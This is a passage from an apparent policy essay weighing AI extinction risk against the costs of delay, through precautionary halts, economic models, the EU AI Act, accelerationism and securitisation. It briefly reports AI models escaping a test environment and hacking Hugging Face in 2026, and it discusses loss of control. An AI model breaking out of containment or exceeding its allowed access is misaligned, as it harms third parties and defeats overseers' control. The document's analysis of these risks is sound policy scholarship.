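A developer might object to premise 3, arguing that people learn to control a technology by building it. Aircraft became safe because engineers studied crashes, and a halt would deprive researchers of the systems they need to study. Scher and colleagues reply that the hardest alignment problems will probably appear only in systems so capable that humanity couldn't recover from a failure. Their treaty would keep today's AI applications available but restrict some research on algorithms, which would hinder safety researchers somewhat.

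For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy in 2019 and 2020. Several thought that better rules would come only after a disaster of some size. In September 2026, the campaigner Andrea Miotti urged governments not to wait for another warning shot (*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*).

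Premise 4 is the weakest of the five, because forgone cures and a rival's lead can also be catastrophes. Suppose a ten-year halt delayed a cure for a disease that kills a million people a year, leading to ten million deaths that might have been prevented. If the halt also removed a 1% chance that all 8 billion people die, it would save 80 million lives on average, more than the delay took. But suppose AI could have prevented half of the world's roughly 60 million annual deaths. The delay would then lead to 300 million deaths, and the halt would have to cut the risk of extinction by nearly four percentage points to break even.

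Defenders of a halt can answer that humanity can resume development later, while it can't undo extinction. But resuming later wouldn't help the people who die in the meantime, and their deaths are irreversible too. The choice therefore has to rest on estimates of how large and how likely each loss is.

A more practical difficulty is that rivals could catch up during a pause. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the two countries without worldwide enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years before someone elsewhere caught up. They therefore want a global halt with inspections. Anyone with more than 16 H100s (a powerful AI chip), or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

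The same researchers concede that their treaty would give up the American lead, forgo useful AI and create some openings for authoritarian rule. They also say the political will for such a treaty does not exist. Premise 4 is much more convincing for a verified global halt than for one country stopping alone, but so far no government has the option of a verified global halt.

Premise 5 raises the question of what would count as proof. Nobody can prove that a new system will never cause a disaster, so requiring such proof would amount to a permanent ban. Supporters of the rule can ask for less than certainty, as drug regulation does when companies run specified trials and a regulator judges the results. The comparison is fair in principle, but superintelligence has no equivalent of a clinical trial, and a trial that failed badly enough could itself cause a catastrophe.

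Developers should still bear the burden of producing evidence, because they profit from new capabilities and know most about their own systems, while everyone else shares the danger. Whether they should also have to stop until the evidence is good enough depends on premises 2 and 4.

### Jones's calculation

Cost-benefit analysis requires probability estimates, which precautionary reasoning tries to do without. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Stanford economist Charles Jones applies cost-benefit analysis to AI. He assumes that AI will be developed and asks what share of income a society should spend to make extinction less likely. In his main calculation, people care only about their own lives.

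He starts from the value of a statistical life, which measures what people pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If each of 1,000 people would pay $10,000 to avoid a one-in-1,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. American agencies use about that value. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000, which is more than annual US output per person, about $85,000.

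Jones then makes these baseline assumptions:

- With no spending on safety, there is a 1% chance of extinction, and the danger arrives once, ten years from now.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- The average person's remaining life in ten years' time is worth about 120 years of consumption today, after discounting.

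For small amounts of spending, the best share of GDP to spend each year is roughly

*s* ≈ *φδV* − 1/(*ξT*)

where *δ* is the risk, *φ* the share of it that spending can remove, *V* the value of life in years of consumption, *ξ* the effectiveness of spending and *T* the number of years available. The first term is 0.5 × 0.01 × 120, or 0.6. The second is 1/(0.5 × 10), or 0.2. The result is 0.4, meaning 40% of GDP a year.

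That is too large for the shortcut to be accurate, because the shortcut leaves out the diminishing returns to safety spending and the growing hardship of giving up consumption. Jones's full equation gives 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%. For comparison, he estimates that the United States lost about 4% of GDP limiting the spread of Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3%. He doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount.

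| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Extinction risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Extinction risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Extinction risk is 0.1% | 0% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
| Future people count as much as one extra present-sized population | 29.5% |

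Halving the risk has the same effect as halving the value of a life, because the model multiplies the two. Valuing future people nearly doubles the best amount to spend, which is already large without them. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including risks between 0% and 2%. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, usually because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

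With Jones's other baseline values, spending becomes worthwhile only above a risk of about 0.24% over the decade, so the disagreement among forecasters affects whether a government should spend anything at all. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% by 2100, spread evenly from 2022, comes to about 0.05% a decade, and a government that accepted that forecast would spend nothing under the model. The experts' 3% comes to about 0.38% a decade and would justify spending roughly 5% of GDP. Both forecasts already allow for whatever precautions people end up taking, so the risk without any precautions would be higher.

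The least certain assumption is how much spending on safety would reduce the risk. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted that many people who work on AI risk accuse one another of making it worse. The commenter, who had not read Jones's paper, feared that spending $100 billion a year might do net harm. Jones models effectiveness ranging from useless to very good, but leaves out the possibility that the spending increases the risk.

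*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion using a different approach. It finds that society should pay at least 10% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid even the low risk that the AI scientist Yann LeCun expects. However, that payment eliminates the risk entirely, while Jones's baseline spending removes only a third of the risk.

Neither result is an argument for prohibition. The government in Jones's model could spend 15.8% of GDP on safety while companies kept developing AI. His figures do suggest that a halt that removed the whole 1% risk might be worth about 1.2 years of GDP, or about 12% a year for ten years. The value of the cures and growth lost to the halt would have to be subtracted from that, and Jones found in earlier work that people might accept fairly large risks if AI also made them live longer.

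At a 10% risk, the same calculation gives 12 years of GDP, more than the economy would produce in the decade before the danger arrived. The method was designed for small risks and is unreliable for one this large, but it clearly favours drastic action. Someone who believes the risk is 10% therefore hardly needs a precautionary principle. The principle makes the most difference to people who think the risk is well under 1%, or who refuse to put a number on it.

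### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported doing so. Signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported that more than 50,000 people had signed.

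This is a strong precautionary rule, since development stays forbidden until someone makes the case for it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, described it more mildly in the institute's press release, as a proposal to require adequate safety measures. "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense," he said (Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). But as long as nobody knows what measures would be adequate, requiring them would also keep development forbidden.

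The first condition leaves scientists to judge whether AI is safe but doesn't specify how many must agree. Most AI researchers surveyed in 2023 leaned towards optimism, yet nearly half of those optimists also saw a real risk of disaster. Some people would interpret these answers as broad agreement that AI is promising, while others would conclude that researchers don't consider it safe enough.

The second condition requires public support, regardless of safety. Even a system that every scientist trusted would still be forbidden if the public didn't want it. The statement is therefore about consent as well as precaution, and people could support it without fearing extinction. Its preamble, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, lists economic obsolescence and lost liberties alongside human extinction, so a signature alone doesn't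 show which danger motivated the person who signed.

In a poll the institute published at the same time, 64% of Americans said superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, claimed that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". Hardin's release gives a narrower finding, that only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Tegmark's 95% would therefore include people who wanted a race with a few rules.

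A government that wanted to enact the statement would first have to define superintelligence. The press release describes it as AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, while the preamble describes it as AI that does so at essentially all of them. Developers also can't be sure in advance which training run would produce AI that meets either description.

Scher and colleagues deal with this by proposing to stop much earlier. Their treaty would prohibit new training runs that use more than 10^24 computing operations, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that is already public, took about 4 × 10^24 operations. Some signatories may not have expected to forbid new models of that size. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader who signed, wants people to develop powerful AI tools rapidly to help cure diseases. A prohibition with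 a wider margin of safety would block more of those tools, which makes premise 4 harder to defend.

Signing required little sacrifice from most people, so the statement is better evidence of what they would endorse than of what they would give up. Eleven months later, Sanders and Casar proposed a ban in Congress.

### From von der Leyen's warning to the AI Act

The European Union has chosen a weaker form of precaution. It was still negotiating its AI Act when Ursula von der Leyen repeated the warning about extinction in September 2023. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no special duties for the most capable general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, but negotiators added some in the deal they reached in December 2023.

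The release of ChatGPT in November 2022, rather than fear of extinction, may have changed the law, though the timing fits both explanations. The European Parliament had already voted for duties on such models in June 2023, before von der Leyen spoke. A later appointment is better evidence of influence. Bareis and colleagues note that Yoshua Bengio, a prominent scientist who warns about extinction, was appointed in October 2024 to chair one of the groups drafting the Code of Practice, which helps companies comply with the Act.

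EU AI Act rules now require providers of models with systemic risk to address large-scale harms, including loss of control and chemical or biological incidents, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Ordinary consumer protection would hardly have produced a duty about losing control of AI, so some version of the belief in catastrophic AI risk evidently influenced the rules, although it is hard to say whose version.

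The EU's AI Act does not prohibit superintelligence. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work, but not building a system that nobody can control. As adopted, the Act presumes systemic risk in models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Scher and colleagues would forbid new models trained with a tenth as many operations, while the EU lets companies build and sell models above its threshold if they manage the risks.

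The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a company following the Code must assign people to oversee, own and monitor risks and to provide assurance about them, and must give those people enough money, staff and computing power. These demands are sensible, but a company could meet all of them without being able to show that its next model is safe.

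The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025 (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*), but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, examine models and order companies to reduce risks. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Only powers that work before harm occurs are useful when that harm is irreversible.

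The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The newsletter's publisher, the Future of Life Institute, organised the Statement on Superintelligence and has an interest in tougher enforcement.

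When OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, it was unclear whether the Act applied, because it generally exempts testing before a model's release. Uuk takes this from a New York Times investigation, which also found that the AI Office's safety unit had only about 40 people. If a developer lost control of a much more capable system, it could easily happen during testing, where the law is least clear.

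The European Commission announced that the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. Critics who say that talk of extinction crowds out present harms could cite this delay, since the duties on loss of control are already in force. The New York Times, however, attributed the slow implementation to fears about competitiveness. The same fears affect regulation of catastrophic risks. In late September, von der Leyen and her commissioners had yet to decide whether to regulate AI more heavily, given how doing so might hurt Europe if other countries didn't follow.

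## Accelerationism and the view that delay is the greater danger

European officials hesitate over tougher AI rules partly because they worry about the downsides of caution. Accelerationists worry about these downsides far more and want companies to develop AI faster.

Three different beliefs can lead someone to this position. One is that an AI catastrophe is very unlikely. Another is that it could happen, but that disease, ageing and economic stagnation will do more harm. A third is that it could happen and that faster progress is the best protection. People often treat these beliefs as one because all three are reasons to oppose a pause, but different evidence would change each of them. For example, an AI agent breaking out of its test environment should worry someone who thought catastrophe nearly impossible, while someone who thinks ageing is worse may already have allowed for such incidents.

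### Three reasons to go faster

Marc Andreessen, an American venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that catastrophe is very unlikely. He reasoned that living things fight to survive because they evolved to, whereas AI is code that people write and run, so it is a category error to expect it to decide to kill everyone. If he is right, there is little danger to weigh against the benefits. The usual reply is that software can pursue a goal without wanting anything in the human sense, as a chess program protects its king without having a survival instinct. Thorstad's objection to the case for catastrophic risk is harder to answer, because he grants that AI systems may have goals and asks why they would go as far as disempowering humanity.

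Later in 2023 Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, in which he wrote that slowing AI would cause deaths and that deaths AI could have prevented were a form of murder. Delay could cause deaths even if AI were dangerous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to popularise the fear of losing control of AI, now makes the most careful case against long delays. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery on a patient who may die during the operation but will certainly die without it.

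Leopold Aschenbrenner suggested in a 2020 economic model that humanity can already create technologies that might destroy it, but is still too poor to pay for much protection against them. Faster growth would shorten this dangerous period and could improve the odds of long-run survival, even if it raised the risk for a while.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to speed up only some technologies. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he proposed "d/acc", where the *d* stands mainly for "defensive". He favours inventions that make it easier to defend than to attack, such as vaccines, air filtration, early detection of pathogens and secure software. He also thinks AI deserves more caution than earlier inventions. His January 2025 proposal is closer to Scher and colleagues' treaty than to Andreessen's manifesto. He suggested building controls into AI chips so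 that the world could cut its available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that began in 2022. Its founders argued that physics favours forms of life that capture more energy, that markets and technology speed this up, and that people should not try to stop it. They also said they had no particular loyalty to biological life. Anyone who seriously holds that view might see the replacement of humans by machines as progress, and no estimate of p(doom) would settle their disagreement with Coxon. Many people who adopted the label probably meant only that they liked technology and disliked regulation.

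It is hard to tell whether these beliefs changed anyone's strategy. Andreessen profits when AI companies grow quickly, so he would have reason to oppose regulation whatever he believed. Buterin's support for an emergency brake is better evidence of sincere concern, although his preference for decentralised technology also serves his interests as a founder of Ethereum.

### The cost of delay in numbers

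The argument that delay costs more than it saves runs like this:

1. Without superintelligence, disease and ageing will kill nearly everyone now alive.
2. Superintelligence that people could control would cure most diseases and slow or reverse ageing.
3. Delaying superintelligence would delay those cures by about as long.
4. Beyond some point, another year's delay would lower the risk of catastrophe by too little to make up for the deaths during that year.
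5. Only the interests of people alive today count.
6. Delay beyond that point therefore does more harm than good.

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live. If AI could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. A launch with a probability *x* of killing everyone would then raise life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

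Hardly anyone faces that choice, though, since even many supporters of a halt want to build superintelligence eventually. Bostrom therefore adds the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. If the risk falls by 10% a year, for example, a 20% risk becomes 18% after one year. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these as the waits that maximise life expectancy:

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
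|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Very slow safety research can favour an early launch, because waiting gains so little. Very fast research also shortens the wait, because the job is soon done. The formula behind the table is

*t* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

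where *p* is the initial risk, *r* the continuous rate at which it falls, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. When the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch immediately.

These waits are probably too short. To get a life expectancy of 40 years, Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die every year regardless of age. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to only about 0.76% of the world's population a year. This matters because the main harm from waiting, in this model, is that people die before the launch. With 0.76% in the formula, the best wait for a 20% risk falling by 10% a year rises from eight months to about 11 years. It would be somewhat shorter if the calculation accounted for today's population aging. For a 5% risk falling at the same rate, launching now is still best.

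Other assumptions matter as much. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, the best choice in the table is to launch now. If people discount future years of life by 3% annually, the best wait becomes 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life before it, launching now is best again.

In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment, when researchers can test the actual system. He warns that a pause at the wrong time could backfire. If an early pause seemed pointless, people might refuse a later one, or development might move into military projects. Chips and algorithms could also improve during the pause, making progress dangerously abrupt afterwards.

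Bostrom also says that the analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* does not by itself support any policy. In a forum discussion of the paper, a critic predicted that people would nevertheless quote it as a general argument for acceleration. Bostrom replied that, all things considered, he would not endorse counting only existing people, but that this view might be one part of a better one.

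### How much risk is extra wealth worth?

Accelerationists promise wealth as well as cures. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction that wealth could justify. He imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in each year of use. Society should keep using it as long as

*v*(*c*) ≤ *g*/*δ*

where *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, *g* is the growth rate and *δ* is the yearly risk. Here *g*/*δ* is 10. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000 and annual consumption is about $40,000 a person, so *v*(*c*) starts at roughly 6.

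The value of life rises as people get richer, and how fast it rises depends on how quickly extra wealth becomes less satisfying, which economists measure with a number, *γ*. When *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. If *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's level, the value of life, *v*(*c*), is then 6 + ln *c*, which reaches 10 when people are 55 times richer. Reaching that level takes 40 years and involves a one-in-three chance of extinction.

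When *γ* is 2, each doubling adds half as much satisfaction as the one before. The value of life becomes 7*c* − 1 and reaches 10 when people are 57% richer. Society should stop after four and a half years, having run a 4% risk. If the yearly danger were 2% instead of 1%, *g*/*δ* would be 5 and society should never start, whatever the value of *γ*.

In a second model, Jones assumes that the whole risk arrives at once and that AI halves the death rate, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

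| What AI delivers | Highest acceptable risk, *γ* = 1.01 | Highest acceptable risk, *γ* = 2 | Highest acceptable risk, *γ* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% annual growth | 35.0% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite wealth immediately | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57.2% | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Infinite wealth and half the death rate | 95.1% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

For someone with a *γ* of 2, where *γ* measures how quickly extra wealth loses its value to a person, infinite wealth justifies barely more risk than 10% growth. On the scale Jones uses, satisfaction is 6 today and can never exceed 7, and ordinary growth would deliver part of that gain anyway. Longer lives justify far more risk because they directly offset the chance of early death. An accelerationist who promises cures therefore has a much stronger case than one who promises abundance, unless extra wealth loses hardly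 any value as people get richer. Economists usually assume that it loses value faster than it does when *γ* is 1.

### Whether future people count

Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. When Jones gives the future more weight, with *γ* at 2, the highest extinction risk worth taking for infinite wealth falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, giving the future more weight raises the acceptable risk from 30.4% to 91.2%, because all later generations would live longer too.

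That second result depends on comparing AI now with no AI ever. If humanity could get the same cures a few decades later at lower risk, people born after the cures arrived would lose little from the delay. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that counting future people can justify very long delays that make extinction less likely.

Suppose that a ten-year wait would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, and that without the wait superintelligence would end all deaths immediately. At the present rate, about 620 million people would die during the wait. Counting only the 8 billion people alive now, the lower risk would save 80 million lives on average, so waiting would be much worse than going ahead. If another 80 billion people could live later, the lower risk would save 880 million lives on average, and waiting would be better. Two officials who agree on every fact about AI could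 therefore disagree about the delay if only one of them counts future people.

A government can spend more on safety without first settling whether delay is the greater danger. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that democracies cannot base policy on the value of the far future, since doing so would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. They say standard cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes, without any appeal to the far future. Someone who rejects a pause for the sake of today's patients could also accept that argument.

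### One text from each camp

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares Andreessen's manifesto with *The Problem* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and with the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which focuses on technology's effects on marginalised communities. The paper examines each text's vision of the future, expected winners and losers, view of science and technology, and account of how much influence people still have over AI.

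They concluded that each text presents the future as more or less fixed unless people adopt its remedy. For MIRI that remedy is a global "off switch", for Andreessen it is free markets, and for DAIR it is community control, including the right not to build something. Each remedy leaves out much of what a government might do. Andreessen believes "everything good is downstream of growth" and portrays regulators as obstacles, so his manifesto contains little about which safety rules might be worth having.

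The charge of fatalism is less fair to MIRI. Its prediction of disaster unless governments act gives them a reason to act, and it wants a treaty because it thinks one could change the outcome. MIRI may still be wrong that milder measures would fail.

Using one text for each camp also affects the findings. If Oldenburg and Papyshev had chosen Buterin's essay to represent accelerationism, they would have found someone who wants to slow some technologies and speed up others. DAIR's text is mainly about how to conduct research, so it is a poor guide to what critics of AI want governments to do about superintelligence. Oldenburg and Papyshev call their study a snapshot and say it's unclear how such ideas reach policymakers. Their study therefore examines the arguments in these texts and cannot show that the texts narrowed any government's choices.

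They themselves prefer that governments learn from observed harms and keep revising the rules. They acknowledge the objection that an AI catastrophe might leave no second chance. They say one possible answer is that most AI failures so far have been visible and correctable, but they leave open whether that will continue.

### Institutions as the limit on speed

Many accelerationists and many supporters of a halt assume that superintelligence would quickly overcome any obstacle in society. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) reject this assumption in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations can change. They also disagree with people who want to protect existing institutions from disruption, and cite resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers as an example.

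Medicine is their main example. Accelerationists expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly, and sceptics answer that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and his co-authors accept the sceptics' point but ask whether computer simulations or reformed regulators could speed up trials. Their question weakens premise 3 of the cost-of-delay argument. If AI were already proposing drugs faster than hospitals could test them, a year's delay in AI might cause few deaths, while quicker trials could save many lives without making AI more dangerous. Bostrom also doubts that systems just short of superintelligence would cut death rates quickly, partly because trials take time.

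Kapoor and colleagues call resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, which limits what any one developer can achieve by aligning its own model. A hospital with offline backups and a laboratory that screens orders for dangerous DNA are safer no matter who built the attacker's AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that restricting AI to a few companies could make society more fragile, because a flaw in one model would affect everyone who relied on it.

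Their view partly depends on how soon AI can automate AI research. In a first round of tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected papers written by leading AI agents. The researchers who ran the tests see a growing gap between open-ended work like this and tasks with easily checked answers, where AI has improved rapidly. They plan to repeat the tests with newer models, so the finding could soon be out of date.

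### Replies from people who expect loss of control

*AI is not normal technology* (2026) says Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That might explain the essay's appeal, but it doesn't show that the essay is wrong. A better objection is that institutions can slow only what needs their permission. Regulators can delay a drug for years, but the break-outs of summer 2026 happened without their approval. Resilience also depends on people being able to repair the damage afterwards, which a superintelligence working against them might prevent.

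The two sides have nevertheless found policies they both support. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) with the *AI 2027* team. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI automates AI research and could escape human control. In the joint article, both sides favour keeping AI from running critical systems on its own, requiring openness and independent audits from developers, and preventing AI from improving itself unmonitored.

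People who fear losing control of AI also object that faster growth helps only if the extra money makes AI safe before someone builds a system nobody can control. Defensive technologies can help against a terrorist with a pathogen, but defenders who rely on an AI system also need to be able to trust it. Buterin's proposed emergency brake on computing power partly meets this objection, provided people notice the danger in time to use it.

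Bostrom's surgery analogy raises a question of consent. A patient can refuse an operation, whereas a company that launched superintelligence would risk the lives of 8 billion people, many of whom would say no. Bostrom accepts that old, sick and poor people generally have more to gain from an early launch, while young, healthy people have more reason to wait. He thinks giving priority to the worst off would favour launching sooner.

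In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that an AI apocalypse will kill him before he turns 65. Someone who shares his fear could accept Bostrom's model and still oppose a rush. If the initial risk is 95% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay in the model is 15.5 years. If the risk is 99% and safety work makes no progress, the best choice is never to launch.

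## Securitisation: treating AI as a threat to the nation or to humanity

Securitisation is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside normal politics. Once governments think survival is at stake, they may stop weighing the harms of haste against those of delay. A government that had securitised AI might make research secret, seize data centres or threaten to bomb a rival's, and voters might accept this.

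### How an issue becomes a matter of security

The theory comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of scholars around Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver, who set it out with Jaap de Wilde in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Suppose a defence minister tells parliament that a hostile state will soon have an AI system able to find and disable the country's nuclear submarines. She asks for power to take over private data centres and keep the cost secret. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) breaks the theory into parts, which fit her speech like this:

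1. A speaker with authority, called the securitising actor, raises the alarm. Here it is the minister.
2. She presents the danger as an urgent threat to survival.
3. She names something that has a claim to survive. Theorists call this the referent object, and here it is the nation.
4. She demands extraordinary measures, in this case seizure and secrecy.
5. An audience, here parliament, accepts both the threat and the measures.

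If parliament rejects a leader's claim that AI threatens the nation, she has made only a "securitising move". The audience that has to accept the claim can be a few generals or party leaders, so a government could securitise AI while most voters were focused on other issues.

A minister can securitise AI even if she is wrong about the threat or doesn't believe in it. Road accidents kill more people each year than terrorists do, but governments have used terrorism to justify wars and mass surveillance while treating road deaths as normal. A minister who only wanted a bigger budget could give the same speech as one who feared a catastrophe, so evidence that someone has securitised AI is not evidence of what they believe.

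Superintelligence is in some ways easy to securitise. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that people are less likely to resist claims about abstract dangers because they have no direct experience to weigh against them. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes may doubt that chatbots threaten the nation, but has no such experience of superintelligence. However, it is harder to convince people of a threat to everyone. Buzan and Wæver's *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009) notes that states easily come to see each other as threats, while it is hard to find an audience for warnings on behalf of the whole world.

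### Threats, risks and ordinary politics

Governments can take a danger seriously without securitising it. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) adapts a scheme that separates three approaches. The last row of the table below applies the scheme to a hypothetical AI model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

| | Ordinary politics | Risk management | Response to a threat |
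|---|---|---|---|
| How speakers describe the problem | An issue open to compromise | Conditions that could lead to harm | A direct danger to survival |
| What they want | The best trade-off with other goals | Better governance and resilience | Defence against the danger |
| What they might do about the model | Weigh its value to medicine against the cost of controls | Test it before release and screen orders for DNA | Classify it and put the developer under military control |

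Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call both the second and third approaches securitisation. Only the third meets the Copenhagen School's stricter definition, because managing a risk doesn't require emergency powers. The EU's rules for models with systemic risk are risk management, even though they also cover loss of control.

The boundary also depends on the country. Chinese authorities treat AI threats as challenges to social stability and national development, and respond with comprehensive, state-centred rules, according to *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026). Where the state already has such wide powers, it is harder to tell which measures are extraordinary.

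### Why Sears thought great powers fail

National securitisation treats AI as a matter of the nation's survival, usually against a rival state. Humanity securitisation treats it as a threat to the survival of all people. This is a form of what theorists call macrosecuritisation, in which the referent object (the thing to be protected) is larger than a state. Someone who fears for the nation may want their country to build superintelligence before its rivals, while someone who fears for humanity may want nobody to build it yet.

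The political scientist Nathan Sears studied how these two framings compete. His dissertation asked why states so often fail to act against dangers to everyone. No world government can speak for humanity, so the outcome depends on the great powers. Sears argued that they can agree on extraordinary action when the humanity framing prevails, but that they put their own power first when the national framing prevails, because they fear each other more than the shared danger.

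The abstract reproduced in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* lists three influences on which framing wins: how stable the balance of power is, how much power domestic groups have over the state and what they want from it, and what leaders believe about the threat. On this account a leader's belief matters, but a powerful defence ministry or an unstable balance of power could still outweigh even a sincere belief.

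Sears examined ten attempts to securitise a danger to humanity. At least four had some success: limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, banning biological weapons, protecting the ozone layer and responding to nuclear winter, the prediction that smoke from a nuclear war would chill the planet. The failed attempts concerned international control of atomic energy, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, global warming, the more recent "climate emergency", biodiversity loss and AI.

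### The attempt to control atomic energy

In September 1944, almost a year before the bombing of Hiroshima, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two leaders of American wartime science, warned of an atomic arms race. They thought the American and British lead would last three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. They believed only international agreements against secret research and surprise attack could provide security.

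An American government report of March 1946, written largely by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, turned this idea into a plan. An international Atomic Development Authority would have a worldwide monopoly over the dangerous parts of atomic energy, as Atomic Archive's *The Beginnings of the Cold War* describes. Countries then could not race to build bombs under cover of civilian work. The report left out penalties for cheating to avoid suggesting distrust of the Soviet Union.

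President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch added "immediate and certain" punishment for violations, which no Security Council member could veto. OSTI's *International Control* calls this his one major change. On 14 June 1946 he told the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). In securitisation theory's terms, Baruch was a speaker with authority, humanity was the referent object and the monopoly was an extraordinary measure.

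The Soviet Union did not accept Baruch's plan, under which it would have had to open itself to inspection and give up building a bomb while the Americans kept theirs until the controls were working. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, instead proposed banning the production, possession and use of nuclear weapons, which would have disarmed the Americans before anyone could be sure that the Soviets were complying. On 1 July, during the talks, the United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll.

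The talks continued without agreement until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. According to *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, the UN dissolved the commission in 1952, and a much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency followed in 1957.

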